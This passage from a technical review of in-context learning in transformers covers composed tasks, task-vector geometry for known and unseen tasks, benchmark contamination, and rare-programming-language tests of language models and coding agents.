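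### Plans for tasks that training never included

Tong and colleagues treat composed tasks in more general terms. Like the memorising solution, their Bayesian predictor can never settle on a task outside its finite list. But if a plan divides the new task into $K$ steps that are all on the list, the predictor only has to recognise each step. They prove that the error in the probability of the final answer is then at most

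$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\big).$$

$N$ is the number of worked examples for each step, and $\alpha_k$ measures how well each example distinguishes the right operation from the other known ones. The factor $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that do not depend on $N$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the gap between the trained model and the Bayesian predictor. Because the terms add up, one poorly learned step can make the final result wrong. The theorem assumes that someone supplies the plan.

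In a controlled experiment, small transformers learned only the operations $x+1$, $2x$ and $x-3$, all modulo 17. Applied in that order, these operations give the new task $2x-1$. The steps $x+2$, $2x-2$ and $x-3$ give the same result, but the first two never occurred in training.

| Examples per step | Error, direct answer | Error, plan with trained steps | Error, plan with untrained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
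| 1 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Guessing would give an error of 0.94. Both plans have three steps, so writing out intermediate results was not enough. The trained plan only required the model to recognise three familiar operations. This suggests that a model that has memorised its training tasks can still solve a new one if given a suitable plan. In a test with Llama 3.2, a small language model, a plan made of practised operations also improved seven-digit addition, but a plan with unpractised operations did worse than answering directly.

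The same work covers familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. Suppose an instruction makes a wrong task seem 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and each example doubles the relative probability of the right task. Ten examples then outweigh the instruction, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. But if every example came with a new misleading instruction that tripled the relative probability of the wrong task, adding examples would make the wrong task seem even more likely.

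Tong and colleagues prove that the idealised predictor's error still falls exponentially with the number of examples when one instruction is unfamiliar, even if that instruction is repeated before every example. Training does not determine the effect of such an instruction, so the proof assumes that the effect is finite and continues smoothly from the effects of familiar instructions. For the actual model, the bound also includes the gap between the model and the idealised predictor.

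The experiment used Qwen3-235B, an open language model, and addition problems written with the wrong symbol. When every example used a multiplication sign, the model's confidence in the correct digits recovered with more examples. When the wrong symbol varied, its confidence remained erratic even with up to 50 examples. These results support the distinction between consistent and varying instructions. They do not test the theorem's case of zero probability, because nobody can check whether such problems were absent from the model's training text.

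### How coverage compares with span

To compare coverage with the span condition for linear attention, we can describe a composed task by a vector with one entry for each combination of option and step, equal to 1 if the task uses it and 0 otherwise. For two-step tasks,

$$(a,b)=(a,b')+(a',b)-(a',b').$$

The task on the left therefore lies in the span of the three on the right. An option that never occurs at a particular step, such as bit 5 in second position, is an unseen direction.

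Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study kernel methods for which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For a new combination of two familiar components, the prediction is always a sum of one number for each component. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives a similar result for images. If a model represents an image as a sum of linearly independent vectors for its properties, two combinations per property value are enough for it to recognise all the others.

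But most composed tasks are not sums of their parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the kernel methods they study cannot infer from $A=B$ and $B=C$ that $A=C$. Direct parity is similar, and the transformers succeeded at it only after the examples separated the steps. A linear layer works without such examples because it adds up the components of a task automatically.

Showing every option at every step is also a weaker condition than spanning the space. With ten options and three steps, the ten tasks $(1,1,1),(2,2,2),\dots,(10,10,10)$ do this, which is all that the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues requires. But their vectors span only 10 of the 28 dimensions, and $(1,2,3)$ lies outside that span. The theorem's learner can still solve $(1,2,3)$ because it treats the steps separately. A transformer might not, since the first step in these training tasks always determines the other two,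 and it could learn each of the ten tasks as a whole.

In other respects the span allows more, because it includes blends such as $(5,-3,0)$ in the earlier example. Separate operations do not blend into new ones. For example, the models trained on $x+1$ failed on the plan that began with $x+2$, although applying $x+1$ twice gives the same result.

Small errors also matter more in parity than in regression. A regression task slightly outside the span leads to a slightly wrong answer, but a parity model that gets one hidden position wrong is right only half the time, even if it has identified all the others.

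## Recognising a known task or working out a new one

With enough examples of a training task, the memorising and generalising solutions make nearly the same prediction, so a correct answer could come from either. Researchers can learn more about how the model reached its answer by examining its hidden states, the vectors that a transformer computes at each position and passes from layer to layer.

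In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (May 2026), Yan, Yang and Zhong compare the hidden states for known and unseen tasks. They trained small transformers on six-dimensional linear regression, six-state Markov chains and rolls of a biased six-sided die. In the dice experiment, a task is a set of six probabilities, and the model predicts the next roll from the earlier ones.

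### Known tasks as corners of a triangle

Let $h_n$ be the hidden state after $n$ items of a prompt, and $\mu_n$ its average over all training tasks. Yan and colleagues define the internal task vector of training task $k$ as

$$\theta_k=\lim_{n\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_n\mid\text{task }k]-\mu_n\big).$$

The vector for task $k$ shows how far and in which direction long prompts from that task move the hidden state away from the average. The vectors add up to zero, so for three training tasks they lie in a plane and form the corners of a triangle.

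A short prompt does not yet settle which task produced it. The hidden state is then approximately

$$h_n\approx\mu_n+\sum_k\beta_k\theta_k+\nu,$$

where $\nu$ depends only on the current item. The weights $\beta_k$ are never negative and add up to one, which places the state somewhere inside the triangle. If the rolls so far make the first die 70% likely, the second 20% and the third 10%, the weights are close to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In all three experiments they closely followed the probabilities $p_m$ in the memorising solution. As the prompt grows, the state moves towards one corner.

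To test whether the model uses this triangle, the researchers replaced the weights with random ones and compared the outputs with the predictions for the new mixture. In regression, the typical difference fell from 2.8 without the replacement to 1.1 with it. The outputs of the other two models also moved most of the way towards the new mixture. The description fits the middle layers best. In the last layers of the Markov-chain model, the effect of the current state depends strongly on the task, and the simple sum no longer fits.

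### A separate place for unseen tasks

To study unseen tasks, Yan and colleagues used the training mixture described earlier, in which three common tasks supply 90% of the prompts and a varying number of rare tasks share the rest. When there were few rare tasks, the hidden states for unseen tasks lay mostly in the plane of the three common tasks. With many rare tasks, the hidden states started there but moved out during training, until their overlap with the plane was no larger than expected by chance.

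A small overlap is weak evidence on its own, because in a hidden state with 128 numbers, a random direction has on average only 2/128, or 1.6%, of its squared length in any given plane. The researchers therefore searched outside the plane for a small set of directions that the model needs for the rare tasks. They suppressed either the plane or these other directions and measured how much of the benefit of context was lost. A loss of 100% means that the earlier items in the prompt no longer help, and above 100% the model does worse than it would without them.

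| Experiment | Plane suppressed: common tasks | Plane suppressed: unseen tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Other directions suppressed: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most 3%. One model can therefore contain both ways of answering, almost entirely separate from each other. A linear formula applied to the directions used for unseen tasks could recover the statistics that a general rule needs, such as how often each number has come up.

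### Why new tasks do not fit among the known ones

Three internal task vectors span only a plane. The probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways, since the sixth follows from the others, but hidden states that stay in this plane have only two coordinates to encode them.

In principle, two numbers with unlimited precision could do this, but tiny changes in the hidden state would then have to cause large changes in the prediction. Yan and colleagues therefore assume that a change in the hidden state alters the prediction by at most $L$ times its size. They prove that some unseen tasks must then have hidden states at a distance from the known-task subspace of at least

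$$\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k}-1}.$$

Here $d_0$ is the number of independent ways in which the correct predictions vary, $k$ is the dimension of the subspace, $\delta$ is the model's prediction error, and $c$ and $C$ are constants.

A counting argument leads to a bound of this form. If the model predicts well on $2^{d_0}$ new tasks whose correct predictions all differ by some minimum amount, the hidden states for those tasks must also be a minimum distance apart. But among $2^{d_0}$ points in a bounded $k$-dimensional region, at least two are within about $C/(2^{d_0/k}-1)$ of each other. When this is less than the required distance, some of the hidden states must lie outside the subspace.

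For the die, $d_0=5$ and $k=2$, so the denominator is only 4.7, and the bound may not exclude anything. With $d_0=50$, the denominator would be about 34 million. The argument also no longer applies if the training tasks are so varied that their internal vectors span as many dimensions as the new tasks need. It requires only some distance from the subspace, not a right angle to it.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the near-right angle, and they don't explain step by step how the model works out a new task. Their framework also assumes that the task and a fixed number of recent items are enough to predict the next one. This assumption failed when they hid strings of balanced brackets among random symbols, because a closing bracket can depend on an opening bracket far back. The hidden states then tracked the whole bracket sequence, and there were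 no stable task vectors.

### Prompts from outside the training subspace

The unseen tasks in the experiments above came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on noise-free regression in 20 dimensions, with all inputs in a random ten-dimensional subspace. They then tested the transformers on inputs from the ten remaining directions, which no mixture of the training data covers. Least squares handles both cases equally well, but the transformers succeeded only in the training subspace. Restricting the tasks instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

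This rules out ordinary least squares as a general description of what the transformers had learned. For restricted tasks, it does not rule out ridge regression adjusted to the training tasks, which also ignores directions that training never covered. Hill and colleagues also argue that least squares is orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformers even on familiar prompts with more than 20 examples. That argument is weaker, because least squares is exact when there is no noise, and one would not expect a trained network to match it.

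For each prompt, they then found the directions in which the hidden states just before the output varied most from position to position. On familiar prompts, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were almost identical from one prompt to the next. On unfamiliar prompts, the variation was spread over more directions, and those directions changed between prompts.

Hill and colleagues turned this pattern, which they call a spectral signature, into a test for unfamiliar prompts.

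| Transformer trained on | Prompts in the restricted subspace that pass | Prompts in the other ten directions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subspace | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

Prompts with a clearer signature also had lower errors. The signature indicates whether a prompt's geometry resembles that of the training data. It does not show whether the model was trained on the task, because even the familiar prompts used newly drawn task vectors.

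Together, the two studies suggest that a new task of a familiar kind has its own organised representation, whereas a prompt from outside the training subspace has none that the output layer can use. This comparison is tentative because the studies examined different layers.

### Choosing the best-fitting kind of function

A new task can also involve a kind of function that was absent from training. As the first section described, a transformer trained on linear functions keeps doing linear regression on nonlinear data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on quadratic functions or small neural networks also kept fitting the kind of function they were trained on. On unfamiliar functions, the error of the models trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of dimensions, which is a known weakness of linear regression.

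Next, they trained one GPT-2 model on all three kinds of function and tested it on four others: square roots, cubes, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a different nonlinearity. Its error on each was comparable to that of the model trained only on neural networks, which was always the best of the three specialised models. The mixed model apparently used whichever kind of training function best fitted the prompt.

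Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni reported a version of this finding in 2023. Their transformers chose well between the kinds of function in their training mixture but did poorly on combinations and extreme versions of them. Wang and colleagues add that transformers choose in a similar way when none of the available kinds is correct.

Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which the training tasks are linear and come from several Gaussian clouds. Cloud $\alpha$ has its centre at $w_\alpha$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$ in every direction. The ideal predictor for this mixture gives each cloud a weight that depends on the prompt. The ratio of two weights is

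$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,e^{\Psi_x+\Psi_w},$$

where $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the clouds' shares of the training data. The term $\Psi_x$ favours the cloud whose training inputs resemble those in the prompt. The theorem states that $\Psi_w$ is not negative if $w_\alpha$ has a lower error on the prompt's examples than $w_\beta$.

One of the theorem's conditions cannot hold as printed in more than one dimension. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of $x_ix_i^\top$ to be at least 1, but for any single input that eigenvalue is zero. The conclusion does hold if the prompt's inputs are evenly spread, so that $X^\top X=nI$. A direct calculation then gives

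$$\Psi_w=\frac{n\,(e_\beta-e_\alpha)}{2(\sigma^2+n\sigma_w^2)},$$

with $e_\alpha$ and $e_\beta$ for the mean squared errors of the two centres on the prompt.

Suppose these errors are 1 and 2 and both variances are 0.25. With 10 examples, the better cloud gains a factor of 6.2, and no number of examples can raise this above 7.4. The preference levels off because each cloud gives every linear task some probability, however low. With enough examples, both clouds lead to the same estimate, so the choice between them no longer matters. The theorem explains only a preference among groups of linear tasks, and the evidence that transformers choose between different kinds of function comes from the experiments.

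Wang and colleagues found that training on up to a million linear tasks did not help with nonlinear ones, and they say this refutes the results of Raventós and colleagues. But the unseen tasks that Raventós and colleagues used were also linear, so both results can be true.

### New labels for a familiar rule

Language models can classify sentences by sentiment even when meaningless strings such as "foo" and "bar" replace the labels "positive" and "negative". This looks like learning a new task, since the strings carry no information about sentiment. Wang and colleagues built an artificial version of this task to find out what the ability requires.

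In each prompt, a hidden linear rule sorted the inputs into a few classes. A random number $s$, fixed for that prompt, determined which entries in a long list of label vectors stood for those classes. One model trained with $s$ between 100 and 200, a second with $s$ between 100 and 1,000, and a third with $s$ between 100 and 2,000. All three were then tested with $s$ between 3,000 and 3,100, where all the labels were new. Only the model trained on the widest range did well.

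All three models failed, however, when the hidden rule was quadratic instead of linear, even though the correct label almost always appeared in the prompt. Training on more labels did not help. To copy the right label, a model first has to determine which examples belong to the same class as the query, and it does this using a rule it learned in training. Success with meaningless labels therefore does not show that a model can learn a new rule from a prompt.

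### When one combination teaches others

*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of generalisation. Suppose a model has trained on multiples of $\sin x$ and of $\cos x$. Fitting a new multiple of $\sin x$ is generalisation within a task. Fitting sums of the two functions without having trained on any sums is generalisation between problems. If training included some sums, fitting other sums is generalisation within a problem.

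One GPT-2 model was trained on multiples of five single functions. A second model's training set replaced one of the five, $\sin 3x$, with random mixtures of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. Both models were trained on the same amount of data. The table gives the average squared error after 31 to 40 examples.

| Test function | Trained on single functions only | Also trained on one kind of mixture |
|---|---|---|
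| Single functions | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| Mixtures of $\sin x$ and $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| Mixtures of $\cos x$ and $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Mixtures of all four functions | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

Both models generalised within a task, but only the second could fit most of the mixtures, including kinds it had never trained on. Products were harder to fit. For $\sin x$ times $\cos 2x$, which none of the models had trained on, the error fell from 0.023 with no products in training to 0.008 with one kind and 0.002 with four.

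The first column appears to conflict with the results of Kwon and colleagues, whose GPT-2 model fitted mixtures of cosines after training only on multiples of single cosines. Neither study shows why the results differ. One possibility is that a model trained on single functions can learn either to look for the one function that fits or to estimate how much of every function is present. Both rules work on the training prompts, but only the second works on mixtures. Adding a single kind of mixture to the training set makes the first rule fail on some training prompts too, which would explain why adding one helps so much.

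Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaMA-3, a language model from 2024, after fine-tuning it on function fitting. The task was to fit compositions, which apply one function to the output of another, for example taking the absolute value of a square. Despite its extensive earlier training, the model could fit compositions only if the fine-tuning data included some of them, in which case it could also fit compositions that were not in the data.

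A test with real software tools gave a much smaller effect. Examples in the prompt raised a LLaMA-2 model's accuracy on requests that need several tools by 2.2 percentage points when the model had trained on single-tool requests, and by 3.0 points when it had trained on multi-tool requests. The 0.8-point difference is too small to be strong evidence.

### Task representations in pretrained language models

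Yan and colleagues looked for the triangle of task vectors in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The known tasks were simple word exercises, such as translating from English to French or finding antonyms. They made unfamiliar tasks by altering the input words or the answers in an unnatural way. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, the hidden states for the known tasks moved towards the matching corner of the triangle with more examples, while those for the altered tasks stayed almost at right angles to it.

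These measurements are observational. The researchers did not suppress any directions in the pretrained models, so the results do not show that the models used a separate mechanism for the altered tasks.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did intervene in a language model, though on familiar tasks. They gave Llama-3-8B 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and then a new query. They also ran the same query after examples that no longer followed a consistent relation. They then copied parts of the hidden state at layer 30 from the first run into the second.

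| Copied from the intact run | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| A 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole hidden state | 65.5% | 98.1% |

With intact examples, accuracy was 66.0%. In another test, Tang and colleagues copied the subspace from a prompt about a different relation, and 58.8% of the answers switched to that relation. When they copied a random subspace of the same size, only 2.3% switched.

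A small part of the hidden state thus has a large effect on the answer, but it is less certain that this part represents the task. Layer 30 is near the end of the network, and copying had almost no effect in the first 15 layers. By layer 30, the hidden state may already contain the answer to the query, so copying could restore the answer directly. The researchers also chose the subspace by how well it predicted the target outputs, which would pick up information about either the task or the answer.

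A model can represent new information without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested open-weight models on prompts that defined new meanings. The models encoded these meanings in their hidden states but often failed to apply them in a simple task. The strongest closed reasoning models in the study could not apply new meanings reliably either.

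Wang and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3-8B could learn an artificial rule, a random linear formula that used the model's own word vectors to assign each word one of ten labels. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, but it did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the word and repeat its label. A GPT-2 model trained on this type of task learned it well, so the task is learnable.

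But Llama-3-8B faced a harder problem than the GPT-2 model. The formula used only 30 of the 4,096 numbers in each of Llama's word vectors, and nothing in the prompt indicated which ones. The GPT-2 model's word vectors had only 20 numbers each. Llama-3-8B may therefore have failed because of the size of the search as well as the unfamiliar rule. It also dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

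### How to show that a task is unseen

To test a language model on an unseen task, researchers have to show that the task is absent from the model's training text. The developers of closed models do not publish that text.

Even with access to the training text, a search for a test question finds exact copies but can miss the same question in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call training on such rewordings soft contamination. They searched the entire post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for rewordings of test questions, then fine-tuned models on natural and artificial rewordings. The models improved even on held-out questions from the same test, but not on related tests. Fine-tuning on different questions about similar topics had no such effect. At realistic rates, rewordings could raise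 scores on the held-out questions as much as exact copies.

Even a perfect search would not settle what counts as the same task. In linear regression, researchers can calculate how much of a new task lies outside the span of the training tasks, but text has no agreed list of directions to compare. A model may never have classified reviews as "foo" or "bar", but its training text almost certainly included sentiment classification and copying. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about language models that identify who wrote private messages. The messages may be new to the model even if its training text contained many other examples of authorship identification.

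One practical solution is to invent the material. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from the prompt, uses new content, altered facts or very specialised and recent information. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), the invented content includes complete legal systems for fictional countries and programming languages with their own syntax. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context. Without the context, GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks.

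That check shows that a model cannot answer from memory. The reasoning may still be familiar, though, because applying an invented law may require the same steps as applying a real one.

### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on programming languages that are rare instead of invented. The models had to solve 80 problems in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the models' training data, so they counted projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate how common each language was. They found about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays.

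The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the strongest solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2%, even when it could revise its code after seeing the errors. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

The languages are hard to write by design, so these scores do not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The scores also depend on what the model is allowed to do. In June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* reported tests of six coding agents on four such languages, in which the agents could edit files and run programs on their own. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%, so access to these tools did not guarantee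 a high score.

The strongest agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language. For Brainfuck and the grid-based language Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs to generate the required code and corrected those programs until the output worked. When the researchers prohibited this, performance dropped sharply. The agents had turned an unfamiliar task into mostly familiar steps, as a suitable plan did for the small transformers in the previous section. Their high scores are therefore evidence that a model can solve a task in a rare language, but not that it has learned to write the language from the prompt.
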